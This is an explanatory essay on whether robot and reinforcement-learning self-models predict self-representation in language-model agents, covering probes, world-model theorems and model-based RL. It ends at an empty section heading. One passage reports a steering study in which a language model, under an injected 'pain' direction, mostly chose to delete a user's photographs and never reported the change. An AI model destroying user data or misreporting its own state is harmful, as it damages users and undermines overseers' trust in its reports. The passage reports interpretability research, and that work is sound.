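# Whether self-models in robots and reinforcement-learning agents predict self-representation in language-model agents

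## What is a self-model, and what is a language-model agent?

A self-model is information that a system holds about itself (its body, state, abilities or actions) and uses to predict what will happen or to choose what to do. Self-models are common in robotics. A robot arm cannot reach for a cup unless its controller relates its joint angles to the position of its hand. Engineers work out this relation in advance for most robots, but some robots learn it from the results of their own movements.

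Language-model agents are a much newer kind of system in which a large language model, the sort of network behind a chatbot, carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. They too have abilities, limits and a current situation, and accurate information about these might help them. The question is whether we can predict when language-model agents will represent themselves from the conditions under which robots and other trained controllers come to do so. This question does not depend on whether any of these systems are conscious. Yetman argues in *Representation in large language models* (2025) that a representation can function without being conscious or open to introspection.

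### A leg that predicts its own footfall

A walking leg makes a good first example, because everything in it is visible. Dasgupta, Goldschmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Distributed Recurrent Neural Forward Models with Synaptic Adaptation for Complex Behaviors*, gave a six-legged robot one small predictive network per leg, each with 30 artificial neurons. When the controller sends a command to the joint that raises and lowers the leg, the network receives a copy of the command. From this it computes the signal that the contact sensor in the foot ought to give at each moment: on the ground, or off it. The controller then compares prediction and measurement:

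Δ(t) = RF(t) − FC(t)

Here RF is the predicted contact signal and FC is the measured one. A positive difference while the leg should be bearing weight means the foot hasn't touched the ground, and as the error adds up, the leg extends to search for a foothold. A negative difference during the forward swing means the foot has hit something, and the leg lifts higher.

The networks learned on flat ground, where the error stays near zero and the robot walks normally. At the edge of a gap, the front feet don't touch the ground, the error rises, and the robot raises the front of its body and stretches its forelegs forward until they touch the far side. In simulation, where the team did most of its testing, the robot crossed a 15-centimetre gap, about 44% of its body length.

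Roboticists call a predictor of this sort a forward model. *On the origins of self-modeling* (Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues, 2022) defines self-modeling as learning a predictive model of one's own dynamics, and treats the immediate consequence of a motor command as the simplest thing such a model can predict. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (Hu, Chen and Lipson, 2022) describes a more ambitious case, a four-legged robot with twelve motors and a forward-facing camera. Before each move, its network predicts how far the body would shift and turn under each of about a hundred candidate commands, and the robot carries out the command whose predicted result scores best. The same predictions can also help detect damage, because something has probably broken if the body moves differently than predicted.

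Even here, the self is not entirely separate from its surroundings. The leg network learned when a foot touches down on a flat floor, which depends on both the leg and the floor. It can still be called a self-model because the leg stays much the same while the terrain changes, so a mismatch with the network's prediction is informative. Hu, Chen and Lipson give the same reason for modeling the robot separately from everything else, since its body stays relatively constant while tasks and environments change.

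Hoffmann (2020), in *Body models in humans, animals, and robots*, distinguishes the lasting body model, such as the lengths of the limbs, from the current body state, such as the present posture. A robot detects its posture through proprioception, the sensing of its own bodily state, using sensors that measure its joint angles. Combining these angles with the limb lengths gives the position of the hand. A system could have good information of one kind and little of the other. For example, a language model might have accurate information about what it can generally do but none about what it is doing now.

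### Readable, used, reportable

Self-representation is a wider term than self-model. It covers any internal state that carries information about the system itself, whether or not the system uses it. Yetman measures this information as mutual information, I(X,Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the average uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. By this measure, any internal state that reduces uncertainty about the system carries information about it. In Yetman's example, a street map of Toronto also carries information about the ink available at the factory where it was printed, but we wouldn't say the map represents ink. Yetman therefore also requires that the system can exploit the information, that doing so enables reliable behaviour, and that the state helps cause that behaviour.

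It helps to sort claims about self-representation into three grades, according to what the evidence supports.

Information is readable if an outside observer can recover it from the system's internal states. With neural networks, researchers usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's activations (the numbers passing between its layers). A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander and colleagues (2020) recovered linguistic properties from networks that could not use those properties for their task. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave a language model nine short sentences, disturbed its internal processing of one of them, and trained a probe to identify which. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2%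 of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. The way the network passes signals along is enough to leave a trace of the disturbance in later activations.

A system uses information if that information changes what the system predicts or chooses in the way its content would lead one to expect. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend testing this by removing or altering the information and checking whether the later computation changes accordingly. The walking leg's predicted contact signal would pass easily, because corrupting it will make the leg search for footholds it doesn't need. Only information that passes this test belongs to a self-model in the sense defined above.

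Information is reportable if the system can put it into words. The leg controller is no worse a self-model for being unable to report anything. Language models can make fluent statements about themselves, but a statement is evidence of self-representation only if it depends on the state it describes, and even a true statement may not. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model (the transformer is the standard network design) because it was trained to say so, not because it inspected its own architecture.

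A model's own reports can also be much less accurate than a probe. Early in the training of the largest model that Rubin and colleagues studied, the probe found the disturbed sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance. By the end of its basic training, the model answered correctly in 89.6% of trials, but this fell to 37.7% when the researchers introduced the disturbance a few layers deeper.

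In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) tested separately whether a state inside a language model can be detected, whether it affects the model's choices, and whether the model reports it. Ferrara took a direction in the activations of several openly available language models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of other bad states, and added it while the models ran. A probe distinguished this addition from a similar one for sadness with 98 to 100% accuracy. The addition also changed behaviour. When offered a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, the largest model deleted the photographs in 80 to 83% of trials, compared with 16 to 29% under the sadness direction. When Ferrara asked that model what had changed, it named the added state in none of 2,880 trials. Two smaller models learned to name it after a little extra training,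 so the information was available but the models had not learned to report it.

Ferrara's intervention shows that the added state affects what the model does. It doesn't show whether any part of the model uses that state as information about the model. A state can change a system's behaviour without being used in this way. Alcohol, for example, changes a driver's choices even if the driver never estimates their own blood alcohol.

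### Policies and how they learn

An agent's policy is the learned rule that maps what it has observed to what it does next. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, a scoring rule assigns a number to the outcome, and training adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a walking robot, the score might be the distance it covers. A policy trained this way need not contain a separable self-model. Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe ordinary reinforcement learning as capturing self and task together in one statistical model, whereas a self-model represents the body separately so that it can be reused for the next task. Researchers have to examine a trained policy to find out whether it nonetheless holds some information about the body in a recognisable form.

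The same vocabulary applies to language models. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) treats the model as a policy that takes a written goal and an observation, in text or images, and outputs intermediate reasoning followed by an action, such as a line of code. The model receives a reward at the end if the task succeeded.

But reinforcement learning comes late in a language model's training. The model first learns, in pretraining, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant or agent by imitation of good examples, by learning from people's preferences between answers, or by reinforcement learning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in general-purpose AI come increasingly from post-training techniques.

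The order matters for self-models because of where the data come from. Hu, Chen and Lipson trained their robot on its own random movements, 100,000 simulated steps for each type of ground, so every example paired one of the robot's own actions with its result. Text is on-policy if the model's current policy produced it, and off-policy otherwise. Pretraining text is almost all off-policy, so a base model's training data include a great deal about what other writers did but very little about the consequences of the model's own output.

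### One turn of a language-model agent

On its own, a language model is a function from text, or text and images, to text. Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, write it as y = LM(c), where c is the input context and y is the output. To become an agent, the model needs a harness, which is a program that feeds it inputs and acts on its outputs. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, define an agentic language model as the model plus its harness.

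Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows a user's request to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and whether it has network access, the current working directory, and finally the user's request. The model outputs a tool call to run the command that prints the README. The harness, not the model, executes the command, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and sends the whole text back to the model. The next output may be another tool call, perhaps one that edits the file. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead, and a single turn can contain hundreds of calls.

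Each of these requests is complete in itself, because Codex does not rely on the server to remember the previous one. Only the text that the harness sends again carries over from step to step. That text has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text that the model can read at one time. The model cannot read a token outside the window (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). When the window is nearly full, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute, which may omit details of what the agent did earlier.

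Much of what the model receives about its own situation is therefore text that another program wrote. For example, the harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) builds its opening instructions from modules that include an identity for the agent, a memory of earlier sessions and a description of its environment. The model has no real counterpart to a robot's joint sensors. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) points out that robot hardware commonly supplies signals about the machine's own state, while ordinary training never shows a language model its internal states. Whether a system without a body could have something like proprioception is a separate dispute.

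The two kinds of system also differ in how many instances they can have. Any number of instances of a language model can share one set of weights, each running as a process with its own context. The basic agent that Pan and colleagues describe can start a new instance of itself from the command line and give it a task. It is therefore not obvious what the "self" in a language-model agent's self-model would be.

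| | Robot with a learned controller | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Body | One machine, real or simulated, that stays much the same between tasks | None that persists; a set of tools and permissions that can change with every task |
| Sensors | Joint, force and contact sensors, often cameras | Text, sometimes images, that the harness supplies |
| Actions | Motor commands | Text, part of which the harness executes as tool calls |
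| Memory | Learned weights, often with an internal state that carries over between steps | Learned weights, the context window, and any files or notes the harness keeps |
| Number of copies | Usually one controller per body | Often many instances at once on the same weights |
| Source of training data | Largely its own movements | Mostly other people's text at first, later some of its own output |

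### What it would mean for robots to predict language models

According to the usefulness argument, self-models form wherever self-knowledge is useful for control. A system that can predict the effects of its own actions needs less trial and error to act well, so any process that rewards good control should tend to produce this ability.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that a separate self-model gives a learning advantage that grows with the complexity of the body, and that this advantage may have helped self-awareness evolve. Their experiments measured the benefit of self-models they had trained deliberately. The experiments don't show that a self-model will form without such training, which is the claim at issue for language models, since their developers rarely set out to build one.

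For robot results to predict anything about language models, the same conditions should produce the same kind of representation in both. The representations should contain information about the same sort of thing, such as abilities or the agent's own recent actions, and be of the same grade. A trace that can be read from a language model is not equivalent to a prediction that controls a robot's leg. The conditions are usefulness, access, variation and training pressure, and an agent can meet some without meeting others. Suppose a robot loses the use of a leg and a coding agent loses permission to write to a folder. Both now need to know what they can no longer do. The robot has to infer this from the difference between its predicted and actual motion. In Codex, the harness adds a message with the new permissions to the prompt, so an agent that reads it has little left to infer.

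Language-model agents could also have self-representations like those of robots and reinforcement-learning agents for a reason unrelated to control. Pretraining text includes many descriptions of AI systems and their typical failings, so a language model could learn an accurate description of itself without ever controlling anything. To support the usefulness argument, an experiment would have to show that the self-representation appears or sharpens when control makes it useful, and that it matches the particular agent's abilities where these differ from the text's descriptions of AI systems in general.

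## Does controlling something require a model of oneself?

The usefulness argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent can control something well only if it has information about whatever determines the results of its actions.
2. Those results depend partly on the agent itself: on its body, its abilities and what it does next.
3. Training that rewards good control gives an agent the information that good control requires.
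4. Therefore, training for control produces self-models.

Researchers have been trying to prove versions of the opening premise since 1970, and supporters of the argument can cite their theorems. The oldest theorem proves much less than its reputation suggests. The recent ones are stronger, but they only guarantee that the agent has information about its environment. Showing that it also has information about itself requires further assumptions.

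### The good regulator theorem

The best-known theorem comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator that responds to events in a system to keep the outcomes steady. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a passing pheasant. The regulator is the hunter's brain, and the disturbances include the wind, the angle of the bird and the hunter's own posture.

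They measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), which is low when nearly the same thing happens every time. By this peculiar standard, a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F counts as good because the outcome is so predictable. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2024) repeats this example from Scholten.

The proof is short. Suppose the regulator sometimes gives one response and sometimes another to the same state of the system, and the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the more common outcome would lower the entropy, so this regulator wasn't optimal. In an optimal regulator, all the responses to a given state therefore lead to the same outcome, and a designer can drop all but one of them without changing the outcome. This leaves a rule h: S → R that assigns one response in R to each state in S. Conant and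 Ashby call this the simplest optimal regulator, and they call it a model because its actions are the system's states mapped by h.

They acknowledged that other optimal regulators need not be models, but dismissed these as unnecessarily complex. Harwood explains that "unnecessarily complex" here just means containing needless randomness. The title and the closing claim that the brain must model its environment both omit the qualification that some optimal regulators need not be models.

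A bigger problem is how loosely the theorem defines a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that a regulator can ignore the system completely and still qualify, because a rule that gives the same response in every state is also a mapping from system states S to responses R. Wentworth (2021) adds in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so a device that copies its input to its output would also be a model. Even Wentworth's revised version shows only that the regulator is equivalent to one that first finds the system's state, though it might do something quite different inside.

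Wentworth then gives a case in which the regulator does have to store a model, because it must prepare for many possible decision problems. It receives some information early, and later information determines which problem it faces. It stores as little of the early information as it can while still deciding optimally. If the possible problems are varied enough that any difference in the early evidence could matter to at least one of them, the smallest adequate memory is equivalent to the Bayesian posterior, the probability of each state of the system given the evidence.

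Control engineers have a more rigorous result, the internal model principle. As Ruffini (2025) summarises it in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, a linear controller can cancel a given class of disturbances perfectly and robustly only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them. A controller that has to cancel a steady hum needs an oscillator at the same frequency. For nonlinear systems, the principle holds only under extra structural assumptions. The principle requires a model of the disturbance's source, which need not have anything to do with the controller or its body.

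### A doorstop with beliefs

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator, but what it counts as a model can be almost empty. They describe the agent and its environment as two coupled machines, each with its own states. Whoever studies the system picks a "good set" G of combined states that count as success, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25°C. The agent is a good regulator if G contains a regulating set, which is a non-empty set of combined states that the two machines never leave once they enter it.

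An observer can interpret even a simple thermostat as having beliefs about the room's temperature. Suppose the room warms by one degree per step with the heater on and cools by one degree with it off. The thermostat switches the heater off at 22 degrees and on at 20. Starting at 20 with the heater on, the room and thermostat cycle through four combined states: on at 20, on at 21, off at 22 and off at 21. These states form a regulating set, so the observer can treat "on" as the belief that the room is at 20 or 21 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is at 21 or 22. The beliefs also update consistently, because after each reading the new belief still includes every temperature that the old belief and the reading leave possible.

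Virgo and colleagues proved that an observer can attribute beliefs about the environment to any good regulator, even a doorstop, which has only one state and achieves its goal by staying where it is. The belief attributed to the doorstop, that the environment is somewhere in the regulating set, never changes. They call such a model trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose state changes with the evidence. They also stress that the observer decides what to treat as the agent, what its goal is and which regulating set to use, so the beliefs depend on the observer as much as on the device.

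Their definition also covers systems that regulate themselves, because the good set can refer to the agent's own states, such as an animal's body temperature. Even then, the theorem attributes to the agent only a model of its environment. An animal that keeps its temperature steady can be interpreted as having beliefs about the weather, but the theorem doesn't attribute to it any beliefs about itself.

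### What distant goals require

Richens and colleagues avoid the doorstop problem by considering agents that can pursue many different goals. Their environment has a finite number of states, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent sees the state and receives a goal, which may be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to repair a machine step by step or else find an engineer. Two numbers describe the agent's competence. The goal depth n is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence that it can handle. The failure rate δ means that, for every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

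They prove that anyone who can query such an agent's policy can reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities. For n > 1, the reconstructed value P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an action that succeeds half the time (P = 0.5) and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error at depth n = 11 is at most √(0.5/9), or about 0.24, so the estimate is rough. At n = 101, the error is at most √(0.5/90), or about 0.07. Greater depth can also make up for poor performance. If an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate at n = 1,001, the error is still at most about 0.07.

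For example, suppose an agent must press a switch 100 times, and each press only sometimes turns on a lamp. Its first action commits it to making the lamp light either at most r times or more than r times. When r is small, a competent agent commits to "more than r". As r increases, it eventually changes to "at most r", close to the median number of successes. Someone who observes where it changes can therefore estimate how reliable the switch is.

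Richens and colleagues trained agents in an environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not strictly apply. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that are optimal only for immediate goals. If success depends only on the very next state, the agent just needs to pick the action most likely to lead there, and it doesn't matter whether that action works 90% of the time or 30%, as long as the alternatives are worse. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can extract even a partial estimate of these probabilities from such an agent's policy. The walking leg's prediction of its own footfall also concerns only the immediate future, so the theorem gives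 no reason to expect that prediction in a robot whose engineers had not built it in.

The permitted error can also exceed the probability of a rare event. For a transition with P = 0.01, the permitted error is about 0.05 when n = 11 and δ = 0.1. A robot could therefore meet this standard of competence with almost no information about a motor fault that occurs on one step in a hundred.

The original proof assumes that the agent sees the full state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that act partly at random, the proof now requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two commitments would already achieve half the best success rate, and the questioner would learn nothing from its choices. The result otherwise changes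 little. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1 at depth 201, the error is at most about 0.08, compared with 0.05 in the original.

The extension to partial observability is less powerful than it sounds, because the goals still refer to the true states of the environment, including states that the agent can't detect. Since there is no penalty for delay, the agent can achieve these goals as well as possible by moving at random after its first choice, and it may succeed without being able to tell. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to the agent's observations instead, the agent could be optimal without any knowledge of the underlying world. Trainers who reward only what an agent can observe might therefore get an excellent agent with no information about hidden facts, including those about its own body.

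### The body as part of the environment

In all of these theorems, the agent is little more than a rule for choosing actions, and the body that carries them out counts as part of the environment. Conant and Ashby listed the hunter's posture alongside the wind. Virgo and colleagues allow the environment's state to include the agent's position. For Richens and colleagues, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that command a, given in state s, leads to state s′, whatever the reason.

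This helps the usefulness argument up to a point. If a robot is good at distant goals, its policy must reflect how its legs respond to commands, because that partly determines the results. But the theorem does not require the robot to distinguish the effects of its legs from those of the ground. Suppose a step forward succeeds only if the motor fires and the floor grips, and the two are independent. If the motor fires 80% of the time and the floor grips 50%, the step succeeds 40% of the time. A robot whose motor fires 50% of the time, on a floor that grips 80%, has the same success rate. If nothing else differs, the same policy is best for both robots, and neither needs separate information about its motor.

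The difference matters once something changes. On ice that grips only 10% of the time, the robot with the better motor will succeed on 8% of its steps and the other on 5%. A robot that had information about its own motor could predict this before stepping onto the ice. Richens and colleagues make a related point about causes. An agent can be optimal for every goal in one environment without information about which of two simultaneous variables affects the other, but it needs that information to adapt when the environment changes. Hu, Chen and Lipson had a similar reason for modelling their robot's body separately. A separate self-model is useful when the agent and its surroundings vary independently, so a theorem about a single fixed environment won't show that an agent needs one.

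*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model that predicts observations from actions, one that predicts actions from observations, and one that predicts how the agent and environment will actually behave together. Information sufficient for one of these predictions may be insufficient for another, so a model of the environment may not predict the agent's own future actions.

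In their example, the environment contains a hidden bit and a noisy sensor. One action resets the bit at random and the other holds it fixed. Predicting the sensor under every possible sequence of actions requires tracking infinitely many degrees of belief, because evidence about the bit can keep accumulating for as long as an agent holds it fixed. But one controller resets the bit, holds it once or twice and then resets it again. Although the environment is complicated to model in full, three internal modes are enough to predict everything this controller will do.

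A model of one's body is part of predicting what one's actions will lead to. A model of one's policy predicts the actions themselves, and the world-model theorems do not require it. An agent can take an action without predicting it first. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that do predict their own actions along with their inputs, and argues that this helps agents cooperate when they are also predicting one another. But these agents are designed to predict their own actions, so they offer no evidence that good control produces self-prediction when it isn't built in.

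### When memory must carry a fact about the agent

The usefulness argument has better support when an agent must infer hidden facts. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that faces one of several hidden conditions, which change what its actions do. The agent isn't told which condition it faces and has to infer it from experience. Suppose two conditions require different actions in a state that looks the same under both, and every good policy is likely to pass through that state. Then any policy close enough to optimal under both conditions must arrive there with different memories under each.

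They also give a lower bound on how much the agent's memories differ between the two conditions. Let ε be the agent's shortfall from the best possible score, ρ the probability that it reaches the shared state, γᵗ the discount on rewards at the time t when it gets there, and g the score lost by choosing wrongly. For each condition, η = ε/(ργᵗg), and the distance between the two distributions of memories is at least 1 − η₁ − η₂, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If the agent always reaches the state, discounting is negligible, a wrong choice loses one point and the agent is within 0.1 points of optimal in both conditions, the distance is at least 0.8.

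The mathematics allows the hidden condition to be in the agent itself, although Yamin and colleagues present this as a result about environments. For example, one robot could have a weak left motor and another a weak right motor. If these faults require opposite steering corrections, a robot that walks well with either fault must have something in its memory that depends on which fault it has. This is the closest any of the theorems comes to requiring self-representation. But if a single gait works well with either fault, the theorem does not apply, and the robot need not distinguish between them.

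*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses bets on the results of actions to work out how much an agent loses by confusing two such conditions. Suppose that a robot's jump succeeds 90% of the time if its motors are sound and 10% of the time if they are weak, and that the robot has to bet on whether it will succeed. If its memory is the same in both cases, it will win half its bets on average, however it bets, when it could have won 90%, a loss of about 44%. In general, the average loss is at least q · 2γ/(1 + 2γ), where q is the share of test cases in which the agent confuses conditions that call for opposite bets, and γ is how far the probability of success in each condition is from 50% (0.4 in this example). Here γ is not a discount factor.

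The same approach shows that how precise an agent's information has to be depends on its tasks. To bet at even odds, an agent only has to know which result is more likely. Nayebi constructs two environments with different probabilities in which the best bets are always the same. If an agent must compare its chances with many different thresholds, it needs something closer to the actual probability. So an agent that only ever decides whether to attempt a jump may learn a crude yes or no about its own ability, because none of its tasks require finer distinctions.

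### Control without models

An old objection to this view comes from *Intelligence without representation* (1991), in which the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so an agent can keep sensing and reacting instead of building an internal copy. Virgo and colleagues note that artificial life research has produced many systems that do their tasks with no apparent model, and cite work by Braitenberg and Beer. In one of Braitenberg's imaginary vehicles, each of two light sensors drives the wheel on the opposite side, so the vehicle turns towards a lamp without storing anything about where the lamp is or how its wheels work.

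Conant and Ashby themselves described this sort of control. When a cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. The brain only has to respond to an error that has already happened. Conant and Ashby considered this method primitive, and pointed out that the cow also senses cold air at the skin and reacts before its blood cools. But the primitive method is adequate if small errors do little harm.

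An agent can deal with its own limitations in the same way. A robot that can see both its hand and a cup can keep closing the gap with only a rough model of how its joints move the hand. A coding agent can try to write to a folder, receive an error and write somewhere else. Neither needs to predict its failures if they are minor, visible and easy to undo. If the robot might fall down a staircase, or the coding agent might delete a database, it would do much better to predict the failure beforehand.

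Richens and colleagues take their theorem to rule out a model-free route to general agents. They are right that if an agent achieves a wide range of distant goals, its policy must contain the information a world model would hold. But part of Brooks's position survives, because the theorem doesn't cover agents built for a single task. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, it also proves only that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. They recover the model by querying the agent with many goals, and the agent might contain no separate component that resembles it. For example, a walking policy might reflect the length of the robot's legs only across thousands of commands, with no single internal quantity that a researcher could alter to make the robot walk as if its legs were longer. By the definition used here, such a policy would be weak evidence of a self-model.

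### Four conditions for a self-model

The usefulness argument is more defensible as a conditional prediction. It gives good reason to expect an agent to model a particular fact about itself if the fact is useful to the agent, the agent has access to information about it, the fact varies, and training pushes the agent to model it.

A fact is useful to an agent if it should change what the agent does, not just affect the results. A heavy robot may climb more slowly than a light one, but if both should take the same route, weight is irrelevant to the choice of route. The results of Yamin and colleagues and of Nayebi also imply that the choice must matter enough, because a nearly optimal agent can still be ignorant of anything that rarely changes its score.

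The agent also needs access to the fact. In both sets of results, memory depends only on the agent's history, so it can't contain a fact that has left no trace there. If a weak motor and a sound one produce identical observations until the agent has to choose, no agent can choose correctly in both cases. The agent doesn't need to remember the motor's state if a warning light shows it whenever the robot has to choose. Wentworth's argument for a stored model depends on the information arriving before the agent needs it.

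Variation in training makes a fact about the agent, such as a motor's strength, worth representing separately. If the motor was equally strong in every training run, the agent can learn the right commands for it without an internal variable that represents its strength. The variation can be in the agent, as when engineers train one controller on many bodies. It can also be in the agent's tasks and surroundings, which may make the same information about one body useful in many different ways.

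The remaining condition, training pressure, concerns whether learning finds and keeps the information. The theorems describe agents that already perform well, and do not show that any training method will produce them. The pressure can also be very weak. If the jumping robot confuses sound and weak motors in one test case per thousand, the average loss is only about 0.04% of the achievable success. A training process could easily miss an improvement that small. Language models face an additional difficulty, because a fact about the model might be very useful to the agent it later becomes and still have had almost no effect on its score in pretraining, where most of the text was written by others.

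An agent could meet all four conditions and still mix information about itself with information about its surroundings, or solve its tasks in some way that nobody anticipated. But the conditions make the usefulness argument testable. If all four hold for some fact and researchers find no sign that the agent uses it, that is evidence against the argument. The same finding would not count against the argument if the agent never had access to the fact.

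### Fixed and changing facts

What a self-model has to do depends on how often the facts it represents change. If a fact stays the same throughout training and use, such as the length of a robot's leg, training can build it into the policy's weights, so the agent never has to work it out while acting. A language model's general ability at arithmetic is similar, because it doesn't change between conversations if the weights stay fixed.

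An agent has to get changing facts from its current inputs or from memory. A robot's motor may be sound today and weak tomorrow, and the robot's weights can at best contain a way to find out which, by making a movement, comparing the result with what a sound motor would have done, and remembering the answer. Yamin and colleagues' hidden conditions work like this, since each stays fixed within an episode but can differ in the next. If the motor can also fail partway through an episode, the agent has to keep checking. For a language-model agent, changing facts include its current permissions, the space left in its context window and whether its last command succeeded.

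Conant and Ashby noticed a version of this problem in 1970. Their theorem assumes that the system's statistics stay constant, and they remarked that if these drift, the best regulator will have to change too. A trained policy with frozen weights can't do that unless it has learned to infer the change as it acts, which depends on what varied during training. Something that stayed constant in training can still change once the agent is in use. If a robot trains only with intact legs, its training doesn't reward learning to check them, and when one breaks, its weights will still be suited to the undamaged body.

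## When do self-models help robots, and when do they form unprompted?

A robot with a broken leg can recover if it can find out how its body has changed. In 2006, roboticists built a four-legged robot that did this. It started with random guesses about how its parts fitted together. After each movement, it recorded how its body had tilted and searched for 15 candidate models of its body that fit the readings so far. It then chose the movement for which the candidates' predictions differed most, because that test would be more informative than a random one. After 16 movements, it used the best candidate to work out how to walk. When the lower part of one leg came off, the robot repeated the procedure, found that the leg was shorter, and worked out a new gait.

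The team had designed this self-model in advance. A self-model is built in if designers set aside a component for it and fit that component to the robot's movements. It is emergent if training rewards only success at a task and the system forms a self-model anyway. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2021) describes another built-in case, a robot arm with a separate network that predicts which points in space the arm will occupy at given joint angles.

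The usefulness argument is a claim about emergence, so experiments with built-in self-models can't establish it on their own.

### How much a built-in self-model helps

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested whether self-models help more when the body is more complex. They used six simulated robots, including a four-legged one called Ant and a humanoid. Each robot first moved at random while the simulator recorded its joint positions and speeds, its velocity, and how far it was leaning. The team used these records to train a model to predict the robot's next state from its current state and motor commands. They left out task-specific information, such as the direction of a target.

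They then trained a policy inside the self-model, without moving the robot. The policy received one starting state and chose a command. The self-model predicted the next state, the policy chose its next command from that prediction, and this repeated until the episode ended. To teach walking, the team rewarded forward velocity at every step, which adds up to the distance covered.

For comparison, they trained another policy with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm and the same number of real states, but without a self-model. When each method had 1,000 states to learn from, the self-model helped more in robots whose joints could move in more ways. A straight line relating the two accounts for 90% of the variation between robots in how much the self-model helped (R² = 0.90).

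Six robots are too few to estimate this R² precisely. Treated as a random sample, they give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.36 to 0.99. The robots also differ in ways other than their joints. A humanoid has to balance on two legs, for example, so part of the trend could reflect how easily each robot falls over.

The team also tested a physical robot with four legs and 12 motors, using 6,000 states recorded by its own sensors and a motion-capture system. The policy trained in the self-model did 3,000% better than the one trained directly on the data. But the directly trained robot never walked forward, and when the baseline is close to zero, any success is a large percentage improvement. For example, a robot that walked 31 centimetres would do 3,000% better than one that moved forward one centimetre.

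The change of task is better evidence that self-knowledge is useful. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used the self-model to train a jumping policy without collecting new data, by rewarding upward velocity instead of forward velocity. They expect a separate self-model to help most when an organism has both a complex body and many tasks. Their experiments support the claim about bodies better than the claim about tasks, because they tested six robot bodies but only two tasks.

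Some of the advantage may also come from extra training, because a policy can take far more steps inside a self-model than the robot ever took. In their longer runs, the team trained the self-model on up to 100,000 real steps, and the walking gait was still improving as the policy approached a million steps of training inside it. Their algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), normally discards each batch of experience after a few updates, so without a self-model it makes poor use of a small data set. A tougher comparison would be with an algorithm that stores its real experience and learns from it repeatedly.

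Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) made such a comparison in *Stealing That Free Lunch*. Their baseline, soft actor-critic (SAC), learns from a store of past experience. Model-based policy optimisation (MBPO) adds experience generated by a learned model of how the robot moves. Kwiatkowski and colleagues had reported even larger gains with MBPO. The learned model helped on six tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of simulated control problems. On most of 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, it made performance worse, and on some the policy never became better than an untrained one. The two collections have similar tasks and the same physics engine. In the Control Suite's hopping-robot tasks, the model's typical error was larger than the quantity it was predicting.

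*A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025) later traced the failures to two faults in how the model learned. The model predicted rewards as well as movements, and because the two were on different scales, it learned to predict rewards near zero even when the real ones were much higher. It also predicted the change from one state to the next instead of the next state, which made its predictions less reliable in the failing tasks. After Barkley and Fridovich-Keil corrected both faults, the model-based method beat SAC on five of the seven tasks where it had failed. Kwiatkowski and colleagues had avoided the reward problem in their main experiments by calculating rewards from the true formula.

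A built-in self-model can help a great deal, but a badly learned one can be worse than none. This is less of a problem for self-models that emerge during training. MBPO trains its policy on the model's predictions even when they are inaccurate. A policy that develops its own self-model doesn't have to use it, and training will tend to strengthen its reliance on the self-model only if this improves the score.

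### Looking for a self-model that nobody designed

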